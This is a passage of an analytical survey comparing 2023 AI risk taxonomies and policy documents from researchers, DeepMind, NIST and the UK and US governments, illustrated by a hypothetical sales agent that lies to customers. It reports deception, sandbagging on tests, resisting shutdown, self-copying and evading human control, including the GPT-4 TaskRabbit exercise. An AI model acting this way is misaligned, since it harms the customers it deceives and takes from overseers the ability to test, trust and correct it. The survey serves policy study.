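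Critch and Russell told a similar story about an imaginary firm, X-corp. Its automated testing system learns to gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, because nobody can interpret the system.

The story also shows why the tree can be hard to apply in practice. Its third and fourth questions are about what people expected and intended, and the best evidence of that is usually inside the company, so an outsider may be unable to tell an honest mistake from indifference. To address this, Critch and Russell proposed making AI systems interpretable and having regulators examine companies that deploy interactive algorithms, as they already examine makers of food and drugs.

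Misalignment appears in the tree but has no branch of its own. Under Type 3, Critch and Russell warned that a system trained on users' feedback may learn to trick them into thinking it is more helpful than it is. They did not build the whole scheme around such failures because, they wrote, most technical papers on extinction had concentrated on a single misaligned system. Systems that each serve their users well, they argued, can still do harm when people misuse them or when the systems interact. Russell himself had once modelled humanity and its machines as one person with one machine, a view he and Critch now called insufficient.

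Their main illustration is the "production web". Companies automate their management one after another, because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly among themselves, mining, building and shipping without needing human workers or customers. By the time people realise that these firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, society depends on the firms too heavily to shut them down. No single group built this web, so the harm is Type 1. It is also a case of lost control that a reader looking only for a rebellious machine would miss.

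A tree of this kind is built to have a place for every harm, but that alone does not make it useful. Critch and Russell pointed out that sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm. They defended their own questions as a guide to where new risks might emerge and which policies might work. For the sales agent, the tree helps identify who should be held accountable for the lies, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know why the agent lies.

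### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Engineers are the main readers of Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends that developers test models for *dangerous capabilities*, which are skills that could contribute to extreme harm, and for *alignment*, which it uses to mean whether a model has a propensity to use its skills harmfully.

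They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- attacking computer systems;
- deceiving people;
- persuading and manipulating them;
- planning political strategy;
- acquiring weapons;
- making long-range plans;
- building other AI systems;
- knowing that it is a model and whether it is under test;
- spreading copies of itself or running other AI systems without permission.

The two halves of the scheme correspond to different routes to disaster. A terrorist could misuse a capable model even if it were aligned, and a misaligned model with the necessary skills could cause harm without a terrorist. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed the cautious rule that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Developers should release such a model only with very strong controls and very strong evidence that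 it will behave as intended.

In this scheme, the sales agent's skill at telling a believable lie is a dangerous capability, and its readiness to lie for a sale is a failure of alignment. Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment testers to ask, among other things, whether a chatbot had learned the goal of manipulating its users. The customers' losses fall outside the scheme, which treats a false discount only as a warning about the model. The losses are too small to count as extreme harm, which the paper defined as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

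Tests of this kind had already begun. Researchers at Google DeepMind were developing a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. ARC Evals, a testing group, examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude before their wider release to see whether the models could spread by themselves. While testing GPT-4, the group had it write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. That exercise is better evidence of GPT-4's skill at deception than of its propensity to deceive, because the testers had set up the situation.

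Shevlane and colleagues expected propensity to be harder to test than capability. A chatbot may say that it does not mind being switched off and still try to prevent it when it has a real chance. A model that recognises a test could also behave well on purpose. If developers kept adjusting models until they passed, they might select for this pretence.

### Harm in context

In October another group at Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that testing the model alone was not enough. They proposed three layers of testing, each covering more of the setting in which the model is used. For the sales agent, testers at the *capability* layer would count its false statements about prices. At the *human interaction* layer, they would observe whether customers believe the statements and buy. At the *systemic impact*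 layer, they would look for effects that appear only at scale, such as a general loss of trust in online sellers.

A separate taxonomy lists the harms that the layers are used to test for. It keeps the six areas of DeepMind's 2021 list but changes some of their names and contents. For example, discrimination now comes under *representation and toxicity*, and harms from human-computer interaction have become harms to *human autonomy and integrity*, which also include deepfakes made without a person's consent.

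The agent's lies fit best under "persuasion and manipulation", a category of harm to autonomy that includes exploiting users' trust. They also fit under misinformation, because they spread false beliefs. Under either heading, they count as harm to consumers. The taxonomy has no heading for the badly chosen score that led to the lies, so a company that relied on the taxonomy could record the complaints accurately and never look at how it trained the agent.

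Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and three-quarters were for text. They found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 14 of these dealt only with stereotypes about gender and occupation. Tests for harms to autonomy were scarce, so a company that wanted to check a sales agent for manipulation in 2023 would have found few ready-made ones.

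The two DeepMind papers seem to disagree about context. Weidinger and colleagues held that it determines whether a capability causes harm, while Shevlane and colleagues warned that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in a seemingly harmless setting. Both can be right, because they can apply to different harms. Whether a false discount hurts anyone depends on how many customers believe it and whether they can get refunds, but one capable and malicious user may be enough to cause harm with instructions for a bioweapon. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel worked on both papers, which suggests that the lists differ mainly because they serve different purposes.

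### Lists that start from law and power

The policy reports appeared in April and May, before most of these papers. EPIC's *Generating Harms: Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald et al., 2023) combined two older taxonomies, one of privacy harms by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove and one of algorithmic harms by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. It lists nine types of injury to a person: physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm; harm to autonomy, relationships and dignity; discrimination; and lost opportunities.

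Each chapter covers a subject, such as scams, deepfakes, copyright or labour, and matches it with injuries from this list and with legal remedies. A sequel, EPIC (2024), kept most of the typology but added some harms that did not fit it.

EPIC's approach provides the quickest remedy for the sales agent's customers, who have lost money and made choices based on false information. American regulators already had powers against unfair and deceptive business practices, and Fergusson and colleagues urged them to use these powers against manipulative AI. They were less sure about product liability, the law under which buyers can sue over defective goods. In 2020 a US appeals court had ruled that an automated risk model was not legally a "product", partly because it was not tangible. A year later, a judge on another appeals court argued that social media companies should be seen as making and selling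 products.

Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, did not sort by harm at all. They treated discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions as results of one problem, the concentration of economic and political power in a few technology companies. That power rests on three advantages:

1. data about people's behaviour;
2. computing power, which smaller firms have to rent;
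3. the companies' status as national assets in a contest with China, which politicians then hesitate to regulate.

On this account, it matters who owns the sales agent's model and the servers it runs on. Fining one dishonest shop would leave those owners as powerful as before.

AI Now's approach shows a common cause behind injuries that EPIC covers in separate chapters. But it largely leaves out harms that would persist if the industry were less concentrated. A small company can also choose a bad score for its agent to maximize, and ten small competitors might be under more pressure to tolerate lies than one secure monopolist.

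A third approach came from RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US military. Critch and Russell quote its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who told a Senate subcommittee in April that the government should make companies report large AI projects. He suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations in training, or 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because such a rule depends on a project's size, officials could apply it without agreeing on what they feared, but it would miss a small model that lies to customers.

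### What the authors left out, and why

The table shows where three subjects appear in each scheme.

| Scheme | Misalignment | Discrimination | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Own category, "rogue AIs" | An example of proxy gaming | Mass unemployment, under the AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Discussed under Type 3 | In a story under Type 1 | In stories under Types 1 and 2 |
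| Shevlane and colleagues | One of the two halves | None | None |
| Weidinger and colleagues | None | Under representation and toxicity | Under socioeconomic harms |
| Fergusson and colleagues | None | Own type of harm | Own chapter |
| Kak and Myers West | None | A result of corporate power | A result of corporate power |

Shevlane and colleagues gave practical reasons for their omissions. Researchers already had tests for racial and gender bias but very few for extreme harm. The paper also excluded structural risks, because tests of a model reveal little about harms that depend on the society around it. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, had helped to introduce the structural perspective in 2019, so the exclusion was almost certainly deliberate. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of extreme harm, which includes a serious decline in the quality of public debate, because such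 a decline would depend heavily on newspapers, social networks and politicians.

Critch and Russell counted harm to individuals or groups only when it was widespread enough to affect society. Their list can therefore include discrimination, but it has no heading for it. In one of their stories, employers use an algorithm that predicts who will be arrested, and no one group is responsible for the whole cycle that follows. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, some of them steal, and their arrests seem to confirm the predictions.

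Hendrycks and colleagues covered only catastrophic risks, and they responded to the complaint that this would distract from present harms. Like Price and Connelly, they thought people could work on both at once, and they added that present harms can grow into larger ones, as when AI surveillance helps a dictatorship become permanent. Their paper discusses discrimination as an example of proxy gaming. A healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, it identified fewer than half of the Black patients who should have received extra care. The example supports their claim that flawed measures already do damage, but the remedies they list under rogue AIs, such as research on honesty and an international off-switch, would do little for those patients.

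Weidinger and colleagues made the broadest claim for their taxonomy. They thought that progress in generative AI was bringing the concerns of ethics and safety researchers together, and that their approach could accommodate both. It does so only partly. Their examples of the "extreme" risks that Shevlane and colleagues had raised were dangerous information and new kinds of cyberattack, both of which the taxonomy covers. But it has no entry for a model that pretends to be safe during testing. The closest is a phrase about AI "circumventing meaningful human control" in the definition of harms to autonomy, and the specific harms listed there, such as manipulation and overreliance, mostly affect individual users.

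The policy groups left misalignment out because they considered it speculative. Fergusson and colleagues, writing for EPIC, compared existential risks to the film *I, Robot*, and the AI Now Institute wanted to address AI's effects "here and now" and not as a "philosophical futurist exercise". Both could cite years of research on existing harms. Still, EPIC's description of the speculative risks includes robots replacing people at work, though its own report devotes a chapter to that subject. The sales agent's problem, in which a system learns something its makers did not want, does not depend on robots or technology from the distant future.

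Later researchers kept several of these divisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, has separate chapters on misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and another on dangerous capabilities. It puts deception under dangerous capabilities and the gaming of badly specified goals under misalignment, so the sales agent would still belong in two places. It has a heading for mass unemployment but none for discrimination.

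AI Now and Hendrycks and colleagues feared very different things, but their proposals were closer together. AI Now wanted companies to prove that they were not doing harm, instead of leaving the public to discover it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to provide evidence of safety before they began training a model. Under either rule, somebody would probably have had to check the sales agent for lies before it spoke to a customer. They would have disagreed about who should do the checking. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended outside testers, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to require external audits. AI Now warned that relying on third-party audits benefits technology companies, because it makes finding the harm someone else's job.

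## The United Kingdom: from twelve challenges to the Bletchley Declaration

In March 2023 the British government gave the danger of uncontrolled AI a few lines in a long policy paper. By November it had made loss of control one of two main subjects at an international summit. Bias had been central to British policy but was a minor subject at the summit. This is partly because officials in March were asking which values AI might threaten, while in the autumn they were asking which dangers needed a new international meeting.

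### Risks sorted by the values they threaten

The government published a white paper, a formal statement of the policy it intends to follow, on 29 March, a week after the pause letter. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), officials sorted risks by the value under threat and made up a case to illustrate each one:

- *Human rights*: someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a real person.
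- *Safety*: a chatbot recommends a dangerous activity it found online, and the user gets hurt.
- *Fairness*: a lender's software learns from biased data and offers worse terms to some people because of their race or gender.
- *Privacy and agency*: devices in the home record so much that they produce a near-complete portrait of family life.
- *Societal well-being*: AI-generated disinformation weakens trust in democratic institutions.
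- *Security*: hackers with little skill use a language model to write convincing scam emails.

No AI system escapes human control in any of the six. The chatbot comes closest to misalignment, since its makers presumably did not want it to injure anyone, but officials blamed its failure to understand the website it was quoting.

This way of sorting suited ministers' plan to regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Existing regulators would do the work, applying five broad principles, including fairness and accountability. These regulators already covered the biased lender, but none was responsible for a system that nobody could switch off, so the government proposed a central team to watch for risks that fell between regulators' responsibilities. It listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" among the risks this team might monitor, and called them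 "high impact but low probability", without saying there why it thought the probability low.

The white paper mentions alignment just as briefly. Officials noted that developers were trying to build "alignment theory" into their models and called this an important area of research. By the four questions used for the other lists, the white paper names the risk but gives it no category or mechanism and proposes only monitoring. A researcher quoted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) still called the plan for a central team encouraging.

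Job loss does not appear among the six cases. In a foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged that some people feared for their jobs but said AI would free workers from monotonous tasks. Ministers later cited the white paper as one of the ways Britain was dealing with mass automation.

### The twelve challenges

Members of Parliament drew up a longer list. A cross-party committee had begun an inquiry in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and went on to question 24 witnesses. At the end of August it published an interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), with twelve challenges for policymakers:

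1. bias;
2. privacy;
3. misrepresentation, meaning fake material about real people;
4. access to data, because few organisations hold enough of it;
5. access to computing power, for the same reason;
6. the "black box", meaning models that cannot explain their results;
7. open source, or whether developers should publish their code;
8. intellectual property and copyright;
9. liability, when someone uses a developer's model to do harm;
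10. employment;
11. international coordination;
12. the existential challenge.

Not all twelve challenges are risks. Bias is a harm, but poor international coordination is an obstacle to preventing harms. Open source is a dilemma, because published code lets outsiders inspect a model and small firms build on it, but also helps anyone who wants to misuse it. The list shows what the committee wanted policymakers to settle, and we can't infer from it that existential risk deserved the same attention as every other item. Its place at the end doesn't prove that members thought it least important, since they asked the government to address every item.

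They were cautious about it, though, and attributed the fear that AI is a major threat to human life to "some people". Elsewhere they wrote that nobody should view AI "as a form of magic", or as a technology that produces sentient machines able to improve themselves and make independent decisions.

The evidence under the twelfth heading covers several dangers. The committee quoted Ian Hogarth's warning about "God-like AI" beyond human control. Jess Whittlestone, by then at a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described new biological and chemical weapons, unintended escalation between states, and damage to nuclear deterrence. These are misuse and structural risks, and none requires a misaligned system. Joelle Pineau of Meta, however, argued that talk of artificial general intelligence "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions.

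One witness, Michael Cohen, thought that countries could avoid a dangerous race if they understood the danger. He asked the committee to imagine a button on Mars that seemed to offer geopolitical dominance but would kill everyone when pressed. No country that knew this would race to reach it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on countries agreeing about the danger, and even leading AI scientists disagreed about it in 2023.

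The committee's proposed remedy was protection for national security. That makes sense against a terrorist with a bioweapon, but it is less obviously useful if a company's own system develops aims that its engineers did not intend. The sixth challenge, the black box, is more relevant to that problem, because engineers who cannot tell why a model produces a result will also struggle to tell what its aims are. MPs discussed it mainly as an obstacle to transparency. Medical researchers from Birmingham told them that doctors already accept treatments they cannot fully explain, as long as trials show them to be safe and effective. This is a good argument for a diagnostic tool, but it would fail for the kind of model that worried Shevlane and colleagues, which behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

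Members of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted all twelve challenges to form the basis for discussion at the coming summit and a short AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but they got neither. The committee published the government's reply on 16 November, two weeks after the summit ended. Its final report in May 2024 returned to the same twelve challenges, according to *Governing the ungovernable* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

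### Two risks for the summit

The government had begun to give more weight to the most severe risks by June, when it announced the summit. In March it had described a new taskforce on large AI models as a way to build British capability and benefit from the technology. By June the taskforce had a mandate for safety research and Hogarth was its chair. Matt Clifford, a government adviser, said that month that AI might be able to "kill many humans, not all humans" within two years. He became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

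In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. A biased loan decision would fall under this definition. The government then narrowed the summit's focus to misuse and loss of control, the two categories it considered most likely to arise at the frontier.

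Both categories are less clear than their names suggest. The government described loss of control as risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", which doesn't explain what might go wrong. Read literally, this description could cover an advanced hiring program that discriminates against women, although the government put bias outside the summit's focus. The introduction mentioned combating misuse "by non-state actors", which would include a gang that used AI for a cyberattack but not a government that used it to watch its own citizens. Critch and Russell, however, had given misuse by states its own branch.

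The government said it chose this scope because new dangers urgently needed an international conversation, whereas misinformation, bias and mass automation were already being discussed in other forums, including the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's talks on AI and the bodies mentioned earlier. For domestic work on these issues, it pointed to the white paper. It did not want to duplicate existing work, and it wanted a focused discussion among about 100 participants.

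Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave another reason in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. Price and Connelly had made the same argument, based on the severity of the possible harm, against Nature's editors. It justifies putting existential risk on an international agenda, but not removing bias from it.

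### Who was missing from the room

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on behalf of Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and union federations from Europe and the United States.

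They objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. They also said the agenda focused on "remote" existential risks when people were already being harmed, including workers fired by algorithms, borrowers judged by postcode, and people subject to biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. Kate Bell of the TUC said working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table".

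ARTICLE 19, a human rights group, complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that AI was being used to watch people across Britain every day while ministers sought to lead the world on safety. Some of this surveillance was the government's own, so participants in a summit concerned with misuse by non-state actors would have had little reason to discuss it.

The letter somewhat exaggerated the summit's interest in existential risk. The UK government's introduction had listed misuse first, with biological attacks and cyberattacks as examples, and both can warrant a meeting without threatening humanity's survival. Four days before the letter, in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the government had also promised discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. After the summit, officials called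 the talks "broad and inclusive" in the government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The complaint about attendance was stronger. A subject may be left off one meeting's agenda because another forum covers it, but that does not justify giving unions so little say in a meeting about a technology that will affect their members.

The government's case also depended on whether the other forums could deal with bias and harms to workers. They could partly do so for bias. The white paper used almost the same example as the letter, a lender that treats applicants unfairly, and noted that the Equality Act and data protection law might already apply. The case was much less convincing for workers, because ministers had left mass automation to a domestic process that had barely begun to consider it. The white paper had no example of someone losing a job to a machine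 or being dismissed by one, its five principles had no legal force of their own, and Sunak said in his October speech that he would not rush to regulate.

### How people might lose control

The UK government's discussion paper of 26 October brought back much of what the summit's scope had left out. Its three headings are societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Under the first, officials discussed bias, jobs and the spread of false information. But they described the overarching risk as a loss of public trust, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" the benefits of AI. On this view, rejecting the technology could do lasting damage, as could losing control of it.

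The discussion of fairness ends with the remark that bias can be seen as an alignment problem. Officials explained that developers cannot remove bias simply by deleting race and gender from the data, because a model can infer them from names or addresses. The model then discriminates although nobody intended it to, much as a sales agent might learn to lie. The government concluded that both alignment and ethics research deserved investment.

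The comparison holds when the developer did not intend the bias, but not when a lender discovers that its software discriminates and keeps using it because the loans are profitable. In that case the system is doing something its owner accepts, so the remedy comes from a regulator or a court rather than from better alignment research.

Officials explained the two routes to loss of control described earlier in more detail than any other British document did. Their account of the gradual route starts with what was already happening in 2023. Organisations were using misaligned systems that caused harm, including medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients, and kept giving such systems more control. Users also trusted AI too readily. In a Deloitte survey that the government cited, 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. The government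 compared the gradual handover to climate change, which many people can see happening but cannot stop.

On the other route, an AI system itself acts to reduce human control. It could do so because a malicious person instructed it to or because it has unintended goals. Officials argued that many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human interference, which the coffee-fetching example in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper also illustrates. Researchers had seen AI systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory, though not on a dangerous scale.

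The evidence that AI systems might also have the ability was early and indirect. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and they were later more likely to agree with that side. Larger models also produced more persuasive lies in simple games. These results suggest AI can influence people, but not that any system was trying to gain power by doing so. No system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help.

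The government called the catastrophic version "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It considered this version hypothetical because an AI system would first have to gain, or be given, some control over something like an army or a financial system, and the AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops on ordinary tasks. Experts disagreed, it said, about whether sufficiently capable agents would ever exist and whether they would try to escape control. Some doubted that anyone could judge such scenarios, while others thought disaster was the default outcome of the way companies were developing AI.

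A companion paper, which the Government Office for Science (2023) prepared with help from more than 50 experts, dealt with existential risk more directly. The Journal (2023) reported that many experts saw "very low likelihood and few plausible routes" to an existential catastrophe. To cause one, an AI system would have to outpace attempts to contain it, take over critical systems and stop people from switching it off. But the paper also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. Both statements can be true, since a very unlikely risk may still be impossible to rule out. Readers could easily come away with only one of them. The headline of City AM's *No10*, for example, was that the government could not rule out the threat.

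Official concern persisted into October 2025, when the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included AI systems that might evade human control among potential future threats, according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

### What the roundtables concluded

Delegates discussed loss of control on the first day of the summit, at a roundtable chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. According to the chairs' summaries from the UK government, they found current systems fairly easy to control and agreed that these posed no existential risk. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. They also could not rule out that a future system might threaten humanity's existence if it were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled.

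The summary's sentence on that last conclusion is almost identical to one that City AM had quoted from the government's own paper a week before. It therefore shows that the delegates accepted the officials' wording, but not that they reached the same view independently.

Their suggestions for action were bolder. They thought tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable while safety research continued. They added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting around the rules. They also wanted rigorous testing in secure environments and thought people should never hand certain decisions to an AI system. The pause demanded in an open letter in March had by November become a possibility in the record of a meeting chaired by a minister, though the British government stressed that the summaries were not its policy.

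Another roundtable, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, covered the harms that campaigners accused the summit of neglecting. It concluded that the known risks of frontier AI to society were "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. Most of these harms would not be existential in the specialist sense, but the delegates used the word to argue that present harms were equally serious. A count of mentions of "existential" risk in the summit's papers would therefore include both sides of the argument.

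### The wording of the Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Near the beginning, they listed concerns that governments needed to address: human rights, privacy and data protection, fairness and bias, transparency, accountability, ethics, safety, human oversight and regulation. They also noted the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They called all these issues "critically important", but for most of them they only welcomed work already under way elsewhere.

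The Bletchley Declaration omits several of the committee's twelve challenges, including copyright, liability and open source. It lists employment only as an area of life where people already use AI, along with housing and transport. The signatories acknowledged risks in those areas but did not mention job loss.

The Declaration then names two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase, which European lawmakers later reused in the AI Act, is milder than "loss of control" and could describe either a rogue superintelligence or a chatbot that ignores an instruction. The Declaration omits the discussion paper's gradual route to loss of control, in which people hand over control bit by bit. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but avoided the words "existential"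 and "extinction".

The Bletchley Declaration said little about what causes problems of control. It attributed them partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. This explains why an AI system might surprise its developers, but not why it would resist them. Officials had given a much fuller explanation in the discussion paper a week earlier, but the Declaration included none of it.

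The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, all familiar areas of misuse. The discussion paper had warned that an AI system might break into computers to obtain money or computing power for itself, so cybersecurity could also involve loss of control. The Declaration does not make that connection. The introduction had left misinformation to other forums, but the signatories brought disinformation, its deliberate form, back into the summit's main business as a danger that frontier AI could amplify.

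The table follows four subjects through the five British documents.

| Subject | White paper, March | Committee, August | Summit introduction, October | Discussion paper, October | Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or loss of control | Brief mentions | Part of the last challenge | One of two priorities | Own heading | Named beside misuse |
| Bias | Under fairness | First challenge | Left to other forums | Under societal harms | Among the broad concerns |
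| Job loss | Mentioned in the foreword | Tenth challenge | Left to other forums | Under societal harms | – |
| False or deceptive content | Under societal well-being | Third challenge | Left to other forums | Under societal harms and misuse | Among the broad concerns, and again under frontier AI |

The Declaration's measures are as general as its categories. The signatories said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them, and encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and limit harmful capabilities. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that might differ from country to country. The Declaration set no thresholds and required no particular tests. Any measures it proposed for problems of control applied equally to misuse.

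## The United States: standards, voluntary commitments and the executive order

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that gave three examples of what can make an AI model dangerous: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control. The order required federal departments to produce studies, tests and rules on weapons and cyberattacks, but not on evasion of control. It was the longest of several lists that American institutions produced in 2023, each for a different purpose.

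### Harms and virtues in the NIST framework

The earliest list came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress had told it to write a guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) appeared in January, and following it is voluntary.

NIST sorted risks in two ways, first by who or what is harmed: people, organisations or ecosystems. According to Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, harm to an organisation includes lost money and a damaged reputation, while harm to an ecosystem can mean damage to the global financial system as well as to nature. The dishonest sales agent would appear under people, because customers overpay, and under organisations once the shop's reputation suffers. This sorting does not separate harm caused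 by a criminal from harm caused by a system pursuing the wrong aim.

NIST also listed seven traits of a trustworthy system. It should be accurate and reliable, safe, secure against attacks, transparent and accountable, understandable in its results, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept in check. Privacy and bias have their own entries on the list, but alignment does not. NIST did write that good practice can help "align" people's decisions about a system with intended aims and values, but it was not referring to the system's own behaviour.

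The idea of misalignment is still present. Under safety, NIST recommended monitoring systems in real time and being able to shut down or modify any that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". It also wanted organisations to make somebody responsible for deactivating systems whose results don't match their intended use. An organisation that followed this advice would switch off the sales agent. But the advice depends on somebody noticing the problem and on the switch working. NIST did not discuss loss of control, in which one of those conditions fails.

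A less noticed passage in NIST's framework resembles the pause letter, which came out two months later. If "catastrophic risks are present", NIST wrote, development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until people can manage the risks. But NIST did not define "catastrophic" and declined to prescribe how much risk was acceptable. It left each organisation to judge its own risks, so a laboratory that thought its next model was safe could continue developing it and still follow the framework.

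NIST also suggested that systems which interact only with other computers, and learn from data that isn't sensitive, may deserve less attention at first. Critch and Russell's "production web", in which automated companies trade among themselves, would qualify for this lower initial priority. NIST added that such systems can still affect safety or society later.

### What senators heard

Senate witnesses ranked the risks differently from one another, and sometimes from the senators questioning them. On 16 May a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect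 on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest long-term nightmare.

Altman replied to a statement about extinction by talking about jobs, and predicted that better ones would come. He did not tell the senators that the industry might do significant harm to the world until Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Altman thought this harm could happen in many ways, but his warning was too general to classify.

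The witnesses were more specific about remedies. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. Montgomery wanted the government to regulate uses of AI, with the strictest rules for those that could hurt people most. Marcus, who worried about manipulation and false medical advice, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. Under Montgomery's plan, regulators would have no obvious reason to examine a model before somebody used it for something risky. Under Altman's, they would catch a dangerous model earlier but might miss a simple program that rejects job applicants unfairly.

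On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei sorted risks by when they would arrive. Bias and invented facts were already present, while autonomous systems that might threaten humanity belonged to the longer term. He concentrated on the medium term, warning that within two or three years AI might give many more people the missing knowledge they would need to carry out a large biological attack.

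Bengio named four factors that determine how much harm AI can do: who has access to it, whether it acts as intended, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. This scheme treats misalignment as a separate factor and includes remedies that don't depend on solving it, such as restricting what a system can reach. Russell proposed an off-switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to force rule-breaking systems off the market.

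### The companies' promises

The White House had announced its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI four days earlier. The companies made eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. They would test new models before release, share information about risks, protect the models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated material, publish what their models can and cannot do, study societal risks, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

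The promise about testing is the most relevant to loss of control. Companies agreed to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical equipment, or copy themselves. They also agreed to test for bias and discrimination. The companies did not explain why a model might copy itself. They set no result on that test that would prevent a release, and no penalty for skipping it.

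The companies specifically promised research on bias and privacy. They made no similar promise about alignment, although several already employed people to work on it.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies that nine developers, including four of the seven companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, wrote for their customers. The study grouped the policies into 13 sets. More than ten sets covered attacks on computer security, but only six explicitly covered the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. This difference is weak evidence that developers neglected the second risk, because a usage policy tells customers what they may not do and so naturally concentrates on misuse. The study also excluded the separate policies in which companies explain when a model would be too dangerous to release.

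### Three examples in one definition

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Loss of control first appears three pages later, in the definition of a *dual-use foundation model*.

Such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many settings. It also performs very well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. Biden's officials gave three examples of how a model might do this:

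1. It could make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
2. It could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target.
3. It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" by means of deception or obfuscation.

The first two examples describe misuse, and the third most naturally describes a model that deceives the people in charge of it. But the order uses the word "permitting" and does not specify who does the evading, so the third example could also cover a trader who uses AI to evade oversight by hiding transactions from a regulator. On that reading, all three examples describe misuse.

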